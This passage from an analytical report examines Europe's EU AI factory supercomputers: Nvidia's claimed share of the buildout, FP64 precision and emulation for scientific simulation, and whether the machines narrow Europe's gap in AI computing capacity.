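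There is a good case for spreading the factories out. Users can reach the computers over the internet, so a startup in Munich loses little if its GPUs are in Bologna. Kyosovska and Renda point out that the United States also has its talent in places like Silicon Valley and New York and much of its computing elsewhere, in Northern Virginia and Texas. Spreading the factories out also gives people in smaller countries a better chance of access, and each host country contributes money that it might not have given to a machine in Paris.

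The counterargument is that a factory is supposed to be more than a computer. Training courses, advice and contacts between companies work better where there are many AI companies nearby, and Kyosovska and Renda cite earlier research from their institute, CEPS, that innovation becomes more concentrated as technology gets more complex. They ask the European Commission to clarify whether it expects the factories to create local AI communities or mainly to supply computing at a distance. Their finding about location matters little if the aim is mainly to supply computing. If the aim is to create local communities, location is a serious problem in Kajaani, the remote Finnish town that hosts LUMI, but hardly in Stuttgart.

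### Does Nvidia power over 90% of the buildout?

In the EU's sense of "AI factory", the French supercomputer Alice Recoque is a large exception to Nvidia's claim to over 90%. EuroHPC JU published *Contract Signed for Alice Recoque, Europe's New Exascale Supercomputer* (2025) seven months before the Hamburg conference. The machine will use AMD's MI430X GPUs, and EuroHPC calls it the heart of the French AI factory. It costs €354.8 million to buy and maintain. AMD (2025) put the total at €554 million, which includes five years of operation, according to GENCI, the French agency in charge of the project.

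A second exception followed on 31 August 2026, when EuroHPC ordered LUMI-AI from Bull with the same type of AMD chip. The price is €387.8 million (EuroHPC JU, 2026), more than IT4LIA, HammerHAI and Mimer cost together. AMD expects LUMI-AI to have ten times the AI capacity of the existing LUMI, which also has AMD chips, and nearly twice its capacity for traditional computing. EuroHPC had not announced the winner in June, so it would be unfair to count this machine against Nvidia's original claim.

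Nvidia's share depends on which machines are counted, so the table gives it two ways. The narrow count covers only the contracts that EuroHPC signed specifically for AI factories. The wider count adds the three general machines that serve as AI factories: JUPITER, DAEDALUS and Alice Recoque.

| Measure | Narrow, 22 June | Narrow, 31 August | Wider, 22 June | Wider, 31 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
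| Machines | 4 of 4 | 5 of 6 (83%) | 6 of 7 (86%) | 7 of 9 (78%) |
| GPUs | 100% | about 71% | about 85% | about 76% |
| Purchase price | 100% | 60% | about 67% | about 52% |

The prices are for whole computers, so they don't show how much Nvidia or AMD receives. JUPITER's price, €213 million, is EuroHPC's budget for its two exascale machines minus the price of Alice Recoque. The table leaves out the price of DAEDALUS, which would add at most four percentage points.

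The GPU counts for the AMD machines are estimates. *SC25*, an article on the chip design site Chips and Cheese, gives 6,768 GPUs for Alice Recoque, based on 94 racks with 18 servers per rack and four GPUs per server. LUMI-AI should have roughly 5,000 if it is twice as fast as LUMI in traditional computing and each GPU is as fast as Chips and Cheese estimates.

Exaflops are harder to compare because neither EuroHPC nor AMD gave an AI speed for the two machines. On the wider count, Nvidia's machines in June had about 212 exaflops for training or 317 for inference, including 90 for JUPITER and an estimated 8 for DAEDALUS. Nvidia would have over 90% of the total only if Alice Recoque had less than a ninth of Nvidia's exaflops, or about 24 for training and 35 for inference. Each AMD chip would then deliver at most 3.5 petaflops for training and 5.2 for inference. Nvidia's older Hopper chips reach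 3.8 petaflops at FP8, and Blackwell reaches 20 at FP4. AMD advertises its new chip for AI as well as science, so the chip is unlikely to be that slow, and Nvidia's claim probably fails on this measure too.

The claim was therefore true in June under the narrow count, on all three measures. But Nvidia's share would then have been 100%, and a company with 100% has little reason to advertise "over 90%". A share of machines above 90% but below 100% requires at least 11 machines, and only seven factories had a computer with known chips at the time.

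Nvidia more likely used its own, broader sense of the term and measured in exaflops. The EU's factories can account for far less than the 800 exaflops in the same sentence, and the private projects that Kyosovska and Renda list could supply much of the difference. Deutsche Telekom's Industrial AI Cloud, for example, has about 10,000 Blackwell GPUs, more than IT4LIA. If all 800 exaflops were Nvidia's, other suppliers could have had up to 89 more and Nvidia's share would still have been above 90%. Alice Recoque alone would stay within that limit if its GPUs delivered up to 13 petaflops each, which is quite possible. If LUMI-AI is counted too, the maximum per GPU falls to just under 8 petaflops, even with Luxembourg's new Nvidia machine added to Nvidia's total. But this calculation assumes that these two AMD machines are the only non-Nvidia ones included. Google and Amazon also design AI chips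 for their own data centres, and Nvidia did not say whether its buildout includes any of those in Europe.

The weaker wording in the main text of the press release, "the majority", has proved more accurate. It is still true of the EU's factories by number of machines and by number of GPUs. It is doubtful by spending, because Nvidia's share in August was only about 44% without JUPITER, which EuroHPC ordered well before the AI factory programme began.

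Ten of the 19 factories had not ordered their computers by the end of August. Nvidia can supply at most 17 of the 19, or 89%, if all ten choose it.

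## How useful the machines are for science

Nvidia wrote in June that the 35 machines would support research in climate science, healthcare, clean energy, quantum computing and fundamental science. Much of that research consists of simulations in 64-bit floating point (FP64), the number format in which Blackwell GPUs are slowest. The rest is AI work, which suits the chips much better. A machine's value to science therefore depends on its mix of work and on the exact chip it uses. Two versions of Blackwell in the same Barcelona upgrade differ almost thirtyfold in FP64 speed.

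### Three kinds of work

A simulation calculates how something behaves from physical equations. A climate model, for example, divides the atmosphere into cells, calculates how each cell changes over the next few minutes, and repeats this for decades of simulated time. *A Precision Emulation Approach to the GPU Acceleration* (2026), a paper on simulating electrons in materials, describes FP64 as the norm for climate modelling, quantum chemistry and fluid dynamics.

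Training an AI model on scientific data takes fewer bits per number. Nvidia's data sheet for Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, lists the precision used in each of its AI comparisons: FP8 for training two language models, and a 16-bit format for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

Nvidia's comparison uses FP4 for running trained language models, including those in AI agents, which can write a program, start a simulation and interpret the output. The agent's language model may run at FP4, but any simulation it starts needs as much precision as it would without the agent.

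| Work | Example | Usual precision | Dense peak of a GB200 GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Climate model | FP64 | 0.04 petaflops |
| Training on scientific data | AlphaFold, language models | FP16 or FP8 | 2.5 to 5 petaflops |
| Running models and agents | Research assistant | FP8 or FP4 | 5 to 10 petaflops |

### Why simulations need long numbers

If a climate model stores temperatures in FP32, the 32-bit format, neighbouring values near 288 kelvin (15°C) are 0.00003 degrees apart. Warming of three degrees in a century is 0.0000006 degrees per ten-minute step. If the program adds that amount at every step, each addition rounds back to the old temperature, and the simulated planet never warms. In FP64 the gaps are about 500 million times smaller. Real temperatures also rise and fall during the day, so the errors in a real model partly cancel, but a slow trend is still at risk.

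Subtracting nearly equal numbers causes a different problem. FP32 keeps about seven digits, so the difference between 12,345.678 and 12,345.671 has only one reliable digit. Chemists face this when they compare the total energies of two similar molecules.

Small errors also grow in simulations of turbulent flow, where two nearly identical starting states drift apart and the result loses one correct bit each time the gap between them doubles. An FP32 number has 24 significant bits and an FP64 number has 53, so rounding error alone can grow as large as the result after about 24 doublings in FP32 and about 53 in FP64. Rounding error matters less in weather forecasts because the initial measurements contain much larger errors than either format introduces.

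Some scientists use FP64 only because nobody has checked whether they need it. *Compute System Organization for High Frequency High Order Wavefront Sensing and Control* (2026), a study of computers that correct a telescope's optics, adopted FP64 as a precaution because the effect of precision on the final image was poorly understood. It suggests that shorter numbers could make the system cheaper. Scientists therefore probably need FP64 less often than they use it, but how much less is unknown.

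### The argument for AI machines

The argument that AI machines serve science starts from the premise that computing time is scarce. That premise is the easiest to accept, since EuroHPC was turning applicants away in August.

The argument also depends on AI doing a useful share of the research. Weather forecasting provides good evidence. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts put its AI model, AIFS, into daily operation in February 2025. The centre says AIFS beat physics-based models by up to 20% on some measures and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. But AIFS was trained on a record of past weather that the centre reconstructed with a physics-based model, and it also takes its starting conditions from the physics-based system.

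The same is true of many "surrogate" models, which learn from a large set of simulations and then predict the result of a new one in a fraction of the time. A surrogate can save thousands of simulations, but researchers must first run a few thousand to train it. The argument's third premise is therefore that the machines can also run simulations well. Nvidia (2026) claims this for Vera Rubin, which it presents as a single platform for traditional solvers and AI.

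Finally, researchers need time on the machines. They get some, but EuroHPC designed the new AI factory computers mainly for startups and small companies.

The premise about simulation is the most disputed. Its critics object that chip designers now favour low precision at the expense of FP64.

### FP64 speed from chip to chip

The table compares each GPU's peak FP64 performance with its memory speed. The figures come from Nvidia's pages on Hopper, GB200, GB300 and Vera Rubin, and from AMD for the MI430X. "Native" means the chip does the arithmetic in FP64 circuits.

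| GPU | Native FP64, teraflops | Memory speed, terabytes per second | FP64 operations per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (GH200, as in JUPITER) | 34, or 67 for matrix multiplication | 4 | 8.5, or 17 |
| Blackwell (GB200) | 40 | 8 | 5 |
| Blackwell Ultra (GB300) | 1.4 | 8 | 0.17 |
| Vera Rubin | 33 | 22 | 1.5 |
| AMD MI430X | 288 | 23.3 | 12 |

The objection is right about GB300, which has about 3% of GB200's FP64 speed. By the earlier estimate, the Barcelona upgrade has about 950 GB200 GPUs and 700 GB300 GPUs. The GB200s would then supply 38 petaflops at FP64, and the GB300s only one.

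The objection is weaker for GB200, which all the other machines in the release use. Its FP64 rating is slightly above Hopper's for ordinary arithmetic and well below it for matrix multiplication. Buyers who want FP64 still get much less of it for their money. IT4LIA, for example, costs more than JUPITER did and has little more than a quarter of JUPITER's FP64 peak.

Alice Recoque and LUMI-AI will use AMD's MI430X chip. AMD puts its FP64 speed at 288 teraflops, 8.7 times that of Nvidia's Vera Rubin, but this is a projection for a chip due in 2027. AMD also plans to put the MI430X in Herder, the next big machine at the Stuttgart centre that hosts HammerHAI. Stuttgart will have Nvidia chips in its AI factory computer and AMD chips with strong FP64 in its main supercomputer. That division makes sense if no single chip is best at both AI and FP64 work.

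Peak speed matters only if the memory can supply data quickly enough. *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (Matsuoka, 2026) gives the example of a stencil, a common simulation step that updates each cell from its neighbours and does about half an operation per byte of data. GB300's memory could supply data fast enough for 4 teraflops, but the chip can calculate at only about 1.3. GB200 could reach 4 teraflops on the same program, leaving 36 of its 40 teraflops unused. Hopper's memory limits it to 2 teraflops. GB200 should therefore run this kind of simulation twice as fast as Hopper despite a similar FP64 rating, which fits Nvidia's claim of up to twice the performance for scientific computing.

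Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues (2026), in *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems*, measured how many scientific programs fall into this category. They ran eleven applications and benchmarks on an AMD GPU and plotted 131 of their computing routines. Memory limited most of the routines. The team projected that about 50 of the 131 would instead run short of FP64 arithmetic on Vera Rubin, because its memory is much faster relative to its FP64 units. AMD has also accepted weak FP64 in an AI chip, the MI455X, which has only 5 teraflops of FP64, and the team projected that about 100 of the routines would run short on it.

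### Nvidia's reply

Nvidia first responds that Vera Rubin still has native FP64. It advertises 5 petaflops of FP64 for a rack of up to 144 GPUs, which matches 33 teraflops per GPU after rounding. The same number of Hopper GPUs would have nearly the same peak, so the improvement has to come from something other than peak native FP64 performance.

Nvidia projects that four Vera Rubin GPUs will run fluid-dynamics and oil-exploration programs three to four times as fast as four Hopper GPUs. This is plausible because Vera Rubin's memory is 5.5 times as fast. But Nvidia assumes in a footnote that each Vera Rubin GPU uses 1,800 watts and each Hopper GPU 700, so Vera Rubin would do only about 1.2 to 1.6 times as much work per watt. Nvidia lists the numerical precision used in its AI tests but not in the simulations.

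The Leibniz centre near Munich evidently considers the Vera Rubin chip good enough for simulation. Its Blue Lion machine will use the chip for astrophysics and environmental research, and Nvidia expects the machine to have about 30 times the computing power of the centre's current system.

The other part of the reply is emulating FP64 with the Ozaki method, which also explains Horizon's higher FP64 figures. Nvidia rates Vera Rubin at 200 teraflops for FP64 matrix multiplication with this method, six times its native speed.

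### How emulation works

The older of the Ozaki method's two versions splits long numbers into short pieces and multiplies every piece of one number by every piece of the other. With eight pieces per number, this can turn one FP64 matrix multiplication into 64 low-precision ones, although the program can skip those whose results are too small to matter.

The newer version, Ozaki II, works with remainders. To multiply 23 by 31, take the remainders of both numbers after division by 7, 11 and 13:

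| Divide by | Remainder of 23 | Remainder of 31 | Remainder of their product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 11 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 13 | 10 | 5 | 11 |

The only number from 0 to 1,000 that leaves the remainders 6, 9 and 11 is 713, the correct product. Every multiplication involved small numbers. The Chinese remainder theorem guarantees that the method works as long as the divisors have no common factors and the answer is smaller than their product, here 1,001.

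The program first scales the matrix entries to whole numbers. It then takes their remainders for up to 16 divisors, each at most about 256 so that the remainders fit in eight bits. The AI units multiply the matrices of remainders, and the program reconstructs the long results from these products. Sixteen such divisors cover almost 128 bits, which is slightly more than needed. The product of two 53-bit numbers takes 106 bits, and summing thousands of products adds a dozen or so.

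### Tests of speed and accuracy

Świrydowicz and colleagues tested Ozaki II on three GPUs in 2026. All six authors work for AMD, which has an interest in showing that emulation can't replace FP64 hardware. But they published their code, and several of their results favour emulation. The table shows speeds in teraflops for square matrices of different sizes. The first two chips used eight-bit integers with 16 divisors, and GB300 used FP8 with 12.

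| GPU | Native, 32,768 rows | Emulated, 1,024 rows | Emulated, 8,192 rows | Emulated, 32,768 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI355X | 66 | 7 | 103 | 134 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36 | 8 | 109 | 127 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 1.1 | 5 | 51 | 74 |

On the B200, the same type of Blackwell GPU as in GB200, emulation made large multiplications about 3.5 times as fast. For small matrices, it was slower than native FP64, which reached 27 teraflops. On GB300 the speed-up was 67-fold, mainly because native FP64 is so slow there. This is a reason to be cautious about the "up to 13.2x" figure in Argonne National Laboratory's *Evaluating FP64 and FP32 Emulation*, a project description that also warns of hidden drawbacks.

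Emulation also takes a lot of memory. Three 40,960-row matrices together occupy 37.5 gigabytes, and emulation raised this to about 120 gigabytes. The B200 ran out of memory at that matrix size.

Emulation closely matched native FP64 even on matrices chosen to be very sensitive to small errors, and unlike native FP64, it gave identical results on all three GPUs. It failed when the numbers within a matrix differed enormously in size, because the entries in a row have to share one scale and the smallest ones lose their digits. The team tested this by multiplying the columns of one matrix by random powers of two and dividing the matching rows of the other by the same powers, which leaves the true product unchanged. Native FP64 still gave the same answer, but the emulated result lost accuracy as the range grew and was visibly wrong once the factors reached about 2<sup>34</sup>, or 17 billion,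 in either direction.

The team used a program from the Japanese research institute RIKEN, so the result doesn't prove that Nvidia's software would fail. Nvidia says that its own library is at least as accurate as native hardware by default and uses whichever method is faster. Bayraktar (2025), in a talk for Nvidia, described safeguards that switch to native FP64 in difficult cases. The switch slows GB200 only a little, but it would cut GB300 from as much as 74 teraflops to about one.

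A more basic limitation is that the method speeds up only matrix multiplication. In ten of the eleven applications and benchmarks, matrix multiplication was not the main part of the work, and Świrydowicz and colleagues estimate that emulation suits less than 10% of scientific computing. Their selection includes no quantum-chemistry programs, which rely heavily on matrix multiplication, so the share may exceed 10% at centres with many chemists.

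Matsuoka, who directs RIKEN's computing centre, argues that FP8 units can take over much more, including stencils and other work usually limited by memory speed. He proposes rewriting these steps as small matrix multiplications and keeping the intermediate results on the chip, so that emulation adds no memory traffic. He concedes exceptions such as the three-dimensional Fourier transform, common in physics codes, which by his estimate would take about five to seven times as long on GB300 as it would if memory speed were the only limit. RIKEN has a stake in the question because it is installing more than 2,000 Blackwell GPUs and designing its next flagship with Nvidia.

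Matsuoka's figures come from a model, and he has yet to publish the measurements. In the model, emulated matrix multiplication on GB300 reaches at most about 135 teraflops, while the AMD team measured at most 88, with a slightly less demanding setting than in the table. For now, emulation is proven to help with large matrix multiplications, but its use in most other simulations is still being researched. It is an optional extra for European centres with GB200 machines, but Barcelona's GB300 section would depend on it for any serious FP64 work.

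### Siemens Energy's 77%

Nvidia's main industrial example in the June release is Siemens Energy, which is designing gas turbines that can run on up to 100% hydrogen. Engineers simulate how gas flows and burns in different burner designs, then 3D-print the promising ones and test them. According to Nvidia, the new workflow "cuts simulation times by up to 77%".

A 77% cut in running time makes a simulation 4.3 times as fast, so a ten-hour run would take about two hours and 20 minutes. That is the best case, because Nvidia said "up to" 77%, and the typical saving could be much smaller. Nvidia also did not say what it was comparing against. The old simulations may have run on ordinary processors, on older GPUs or with different software, and the number of chips may have changed too. The result would be impressive if a few GPUs replaced a large cluster of processors, but rather poor if many GPUs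 replaced a single server.

The time saved on the whole design is smaller still, because printing and testing a burner takes as long as before. If simulation took half of each design cycle, cutting simulation time by 77% would shorten the cycle by 38%. The example shows that engineers use GPUs for physical simulation as well as AI. But Nvidia did not connect it to any of the 35 supercomputers, so it is not evidence of what those machines can do.

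### Fifty qubits on JUPITER

In the release's best-documented scientific result, researchers from Jülich and Nvidia used JUPITER to simulate a quantum computer with 50 qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits. Such simulations let scientists test quantum algorithms without the errors of current quantum hardware. *Universal Quantum Computer Simulation of 50 Qubits on Europe's First Exascale Supercomputer* (De Raedt, Kraus and colleagues, 2025) mentions a quantum chip that got a simple four-bit addition right only 70 to 80% of the time.

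The difficulty is memory. Fifty qubits have 2<sup>50</sup> possible combinations of zeros and ones, about 1.126 quadrillion, and the simulator must store a complex number for each. A complex number consists of two ordinary numbers of eight bytes each at FP64, so the total is 2<sup>50</sup> × 16 = 2<sup>54</sup> bytes, or 18 petabytes.

JUPITER has about 5.2 petabytes of memory, but the simulator can't use all of it. Each extra qubit doubles the data, so the simulator uses 16,384 of the roughly 24,000 chips and 128 gibibytes on each, both powers of two. That comes to 2.25 petabytes, exactly an eighth of the memory FP64 requires.

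The team closed the gap by storing each complex number in two bytes instead of 16. The program stores each number as a size and an angle, and adjusts the encoding to suit the calculation as it runs. The GPUs' memory was still too small, so the team put part of the data in the memory of the neighbouring CPUs and moved it to the GPUs as needed. In a test on one chip, the program ran 8.3 times as fast with planned transfers as it did when the operating system decided where to place the data.

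Shorter numbers save time as well as space. With 45 qubits on 4,096 GPUs, the benchmark took 43 seconds in the two-byte format and 124 seconds at FP64. The encoding requires extra arithmetic, but the machine sends much less data over the network.

The two-byte format reduces precision. The main benchmark uses operations that lose no precision in this format, so the team also had the simulated computer add 21,346,502 and 12,207,929, which takes 1,001 quantum operations. All 25 bits of the sum were correct. Some other properties of the qubits, which should have been exactly 0.5, came out between 0.48 and 0.52. De Raedt and colleagues caution that it is hard to predict which calculations will lose more accuracy. At FP64, JUPITER can simulate only 47 qubits.

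Nvidia's phrase "fully simulating" is fair in that the program can run any 50-qubit circuit, though not at full precision. The team needed a large memory, a fast link between CPU and GPU, and a clever way to store numbers, so the result depended little on AI exaflops.

JUPITER also runs more conventional simulations. The Jülich centre's director, Thomas Lippert, said in Porter's post that researchers could now simulate the global climate at kilometre-scale resolution. This kind of physical simulation benefits from the same FP64 performance that gave JUPITER its Linpack result.

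### What CUDA-Q does

CUDA-Q is Nvidia's software for programs that run partly on a quantum processor and partly on ordinary chips. A programmer can write the quantum part once and run it on different kinds of quantum hardware, or simulate it on GPUs when the hardware is unavailable.

The projects in the release mostly connect systems. At CINECA in Bologna, the French company Pasqal is linking its quantum processor to the supercomputer's job scheduler through CUDA-Q. In Barcelona, Qilimanjaro has built CUDA-Q into the programming kit for its quantum computer, but in June it was still working to make the processor itself available through CUDA-Q. The German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS is connecting CUDA-Q to Qrisp, a quantum programming language. Nvidia reported no scientific findings from these three projects. The 50-qubit simulator is a separate program, written in Fortran.

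## Whether the machines close Europe's computing gap

Europe has about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity and the United States about 75%, according to an Associated Press report that ABC News carried in October 2026. The 800 AI exaflops in Nvidia's announcement would barely change that. The 40,000 to 80,000 Blackwell GPUs needed to supply them would draw 83 to 166 megawatts at full load, on the middle assumptions used earlier for IT4LIA. The world had about 30 gigawatts of AI data centres at the start of 2026, according to *Compute Forecast* by Europe 2031, a scenario project about Europe's future with AI. The GPUs would make up 0.3 to 0.6% of that capacity. If the 800 exaflops were a dense FP8 figure, 160,000 GPUs would be needed, and they would still make up only 1.1%.

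### What the gap measures

Europe's 5% counts the hardware located in Europe, whoever owns it. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. If one of them builds a data centre in Sweden, Europe's share rises, but an American company decides who may use it. A startup in Berlin can also rent GPUs in Virginia, which don't count towards Europe's share. European companies may therefore have much better access to computing than the 5% suggests, as long as they can pay and the owners are willing to rent.

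The size of the largest single machine also matters. The GPUs training a model exchange data constantly, so a country can't simply add up the speeds of ten small machines. Europe is far behind by this measure. JUPITER has 24,000 GPUs, while Colossus, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, already had 200,000 AI chips in March 2025.

The measured gap also depends on the unit. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a digest from the Japanese bank, reports that the United States has about 45% of the world's data centres, 60% of their total capacity and 75% of their computing power. Counting sites makes the American lead look smallest because American data centres are larger and hold more AI chips. Nvidia's count of 35 supercomputers likewise leaves out differences in size and computing power.

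### Where the percentages come from

The Associated Press did not name a source for its figures, but the 75% matches *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of 500 machines from 2019 to 2025. The study found that the United States had 75% of the machines' combined performance, China had 15%, and all other countries had 10%. Epoch AI, the research group that publishes the data, noted in May 2025 that Germany, Japan and France, once leaders in supercomputing, now had only marginal roles.

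Pilz, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *GPU Clusters*, estimate that the 500 machines provide 10 to 20% of the world's GPU cluster performance. They think the distribution is still broadly representative, although companies and sectors differ in how much they disclose. Any error probably makes Europe look stronger than it is, because EuroHPC announces even a 400-GPU machine in detail, while a private company can keep a much larger one secret.

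In October 2026 Epoch AI published an estimate based on a different method, which uses customs records and domestic production data to trace chips to the countries where they end up. By this estimate, 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. The two methods use such different data that they are unlikely to agree by chance, so the US figure is fairly reliable.

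The European figure is less certain. Europe 2031 also uses 5%, but as an assumption, and mentions that analysts reported 6 to 7% for early 2025. Different definitions of Europe may explain part of the difference. *Global Data Center Distribution by Region and Operator*, a web page of uncertain quality, gives the EU under 5% and Norway about 1.8%, for a total of 6 to 7%.

Europe's share may have fallen further. Europe 2031 lists known and announced AI data centres of at least 10 megawatts and expects them to total about 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026. It estimates that world capacity is growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, world capacity would rise from 30 gigawatts to 66 by the same date, and Europe's share would be only 3%. The share would be higher if the list is incomplete, as Europe 2031 acknowledges it may be, or if world capacity grows more slowly this year.

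This growth makes the gap hard to close. Europe's 5% share of 30 gigawatts is 1.5 gigawatts. To keep that share while the world total grows 2.2-fold in a year, Europe has to add 1.8 gigawatts, equivalent to more than 100 machines the size of IT4LIA. Europe 2031 forecasts that Europe's share will rise briefly to 8% in 2028 and then fall to slightly above 5% in 2031, even if companies and governments build most of what they have announced.

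### The gap on Nvidia's scale

By Nvidia's own ratings, the five European machines together have an eighth of the training speed of Solstice, a system with 100,000 Blackwell GPUs planned for Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. The European machines total 125 training exaflops, and Porter gave a figure of 1,000 for Solstice. That figure works out to 10 petaflops per GPU, the same rate Nvidia used for most of its European examples. Argonne is also getting a second machine, Equinox, which will have 10,000 GPUs, more than IT4LIA.

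All of Europe's buildout amounts to 80% of this one American government computer if Nvidia's figure of 800 exaflops refers to training, or 40% if it refers to inference.

Europe's share of AI computing is larger when only public research machines are counted. In November 2025 Porter put the total AI performance of more than 80 scientific systems unveiled worldwide in the previous year at 4,500 exaflops. Europe's 800 would be 18% of that, several times its share of all AI computing. The percentage is only a rough guide, because the two totals cover different periods and perhaps different kinds of systems. Companies own most of the computing outside public research, and the private sector's share of capacity grew from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, according to Pilz and colleagues.

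The private sector has pulled far ahead, as its largest sites show. In November 2026 Epoch AI named SpaceX's Colossus 2, in Tennessee, as the world's largest AI data centre. China has a gap too. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. Two sites that Amazon built with the AI company Anthropic held an estimated 1.3 million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips in January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales Documentation*. A Trainium2 has about a quarter of a Blackwell GPU's dense FP8 speed, so by that measure the two sites were equivalent to some 340,000 Blackwell GPUs.

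| System | Chips | Training exaflops on Nvidia's scale |
|---|---|---|
| IT4LIA | about 8,200 Blackwell | 82 |
| Nvidia's five European examples | not all given | 125 |
| Solstice | 100,000 Blackwell | 1,000 |
| Amazon and Anthropic's two sites | 1.3 million Trainium2 | about 3,400 (converted) |

### What became of the June 2025 plans

The private computing capacity planned for Europe is much larger than that of the machines in the 2026 announcement. The 3,000 exaflops that Nvidia announced in June 2025 would take 150,000 Blackwell GPUs at 20 petaflops each.

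The orders Nvidia described were much smaller. The French AI developer Mistral planned 18,000 "Grace Blackwell systems" in a first phase, and the cloud companies Nebius and Nscale planned 14,000 GPUs in the United Kingdom. Another 10,000 were to go to an industrial cloud in Germany. These add up to 42,000 GPUs, or 60,000 if each of Mistral's systems has two, as Nvidia's GB200 module does. Nvidia therefore gave no chip count for between 60 and 72% of the 3,000 exaflops. Some of that remainder presumably belonged to later phases, to the Italian AI company Domyn, and to telecom companies such as Orange and Telefónica.

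The German project is the clearest success. Deutsche Telekom opened it in Munich in February 2026, and by November it was full. Its customers include Siemens and Daimler Truck, and developers are training a German language model, Soofi, there. Bernhard reports in *Ausverkauft* ("Sold out") that Telekom will double the number of high-performance chips for just under €250 million, after spending around €1 billion on the first stage. Telekom hasn't disclosed how many chips it will add or when they will arrive. The expansion will bring the site to 20 megawatts, slightly more than the estimate for IT4LIA.

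It is unclear how much of the French, British and Italian capacity is running. Domyn was to train its next model on its own supercomputer, Colosseum, but has also been using EuroHPC machines.

Public plans have also shrunk before contracts were signed. In November 2025 Kyosovska and Renda listed more than 20,000 GPUs for IT4LIA and at least 2,100 for Luxembourg's MeluXina-AI. The contracts signed in 2026 provide just over 8,000 for IT4LIA and 1,008 for MeluXina-AI, together less than half the number listed. The buyers may have chosen fewer but faster chips, so computing power probably fell by less than the number of GPUs.

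### Is computing the bottleneck?

The argument that the new machines help close the gap depends on three assumptions: that a shortage of computing is what holds European AI back, that the machines supply the kind of computing Europe lacks, and that many separate machines can do the work of one large one.

Investors and buyers provide some evidence that Europe is short of computing power. "The big bottleneck is compute," Jeannette zu Fürstenberg of the investment firm General Catalyst told the Associated Press. EuroHPC was rejecting applications for computing time in August, but startups get that time for free, and almost anything useful runs out when it is free. Telekom's full data centre is stronger evidence, because its customers pay. Bavaria's premier, Markus Söder, praised the centre as an investment made without state money, according to Bayerische Staatszeitung.

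The think tank interface argues that the European Commission neglects demand because it treats a lack of hardware as the main reason Europe hasn't realised its potential in AI. It says a very large data centre needs either one or a few customers with enormous workloads, as in the United States and China, or many customers with small and medium ones. Europe has few companies with enormous workloads, and finding enough customers with smaller ones takes time.

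Telekom's experience fits both sides. Ferri Abolhassan, the board member in charge of the Munich site, said he could easily fill another six or seven floors. But he also said that money, land and even electricity were available, and that the hard part was finding enough use to pay back the investment. Customers mainly wanted the top Blackwell chips, and the site's other class of GPU was harder to sell. A shortage of capacity at a site of 10 or 20 megawatts therefore doesn't show that Europe could fill one ten times as large.

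Today's shortage of computing may not be Europe's only constraint. Kyosovska and Renda also list expensive energy, weak capital markets and the difficulty of keeping talented people in Europe. More GPUs would do little about the last two.

### Do the machines supply the right kind?

The machines mostly close the gap for a startup that wants to adapt an existing model. EuroHPC's largest award, 2.4 million GPU-hours, would provide about 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations on Blackwell GPUs running at 40% of their dense FP8 peak. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training exceeds 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so a single award could in principle take a company past the threshold that lawmakers chose for the most powerful models.

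The machines are much less suited to serving customers, because EuroHPC's awards last a year at most. The startup would still have to rent commercial capacity for its product, perhaps from an American cloud company.

Public machines relieve the commercial market slightly, because every training run in Bologna leaves rented GPUs free for someone else. Even if EuroHPC gave companies its entire half of IT4LIA, they would have the equivalent of about 4,100 GPUs, less than half of what Telekom installed in Munich in its first stage.

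### Can many machines replace one?

Separate machines work well for many small jobs. Ten sites can serve a hundred startups that each need 50 GPUs as well as one site can. Inference also divides easily, since each site can hold a copy of the finished model and handle its share of the requests.

Training one large model is harder to divide between sites. Suppose the model has 500 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and each adjustment takes two bytes. Two sites training it together must exchange a terabyte of adjustments after every step. A connection of 100 gigabits per second takes 80 seconds to carry that in one direction. If the calculation takes ten seconds, the GPUs are idle most of the time. Inside one machine, thousands of faster links carry the data in parallel.

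Researchers have found that each site can instead train its own copy of the model for several hundred steps before combining it with the others. In the example, combining them every 500 steps would mean 80 seconds of communication after every 5,000 seconds of work, which is tolerable. But the copies diverge between exchanges, and combining them can somewhat reduce the model's quality or require extra training.

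Linking the five machines Nvidia gave as examples would bring only a modest gain, even if the links were perfect. IT4LIA has 82 of their 125 training exaflops, so adding the other four would make a training run at most 1.5 times as fast as on IT4LIA alone. Centres in four countries would have to clear their schedules at the same time, and their GPUs, networks and storage would have to work together. Kyosovska and Renda found that the regions with AI factories hardly collaborate at present.

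A new consortium nevertheless wants to build one very large facility from several sites. Nokia, Nscale, Telia, Verda and Skeleton call their project AI Gigafactory Northern, according to *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026). The sites would be in Oulu in Finland, Iru in Estonia, Valmiera in Latvia and a place in Sweden that the partners haven't chosen yet. Nokia would supply the network between them. The facility could easily serve many customers at once, but it is an open question whether it could train one model across the Baltic Sea as efficiently as a single site could.

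### A very large training run in Bologna

Europe doesn't need a machine the size of Solstice to train a very large model, such as one that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk.

IT4LIA could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 71 days. Its 8,200 GPUs each have a dense FP8 peak of 5 petaflops, for a total of 41 exaflops. At 40% utilisation, which is respectable for a large language model, the machine performs 1.64 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second and would need 6.1 million seconds. The table applies the same assumptions to other machines, but uses a dense FP8 peak of 1.9 petaflops for JUPITER's older chips.

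| Machine | GPUs | Time for 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
|---|---|---|
| Mimer | 400 | about 4 years |
| HammerHAI | 860 | about 22 months |
| IT4LIA | about 8,200 | 71 days |
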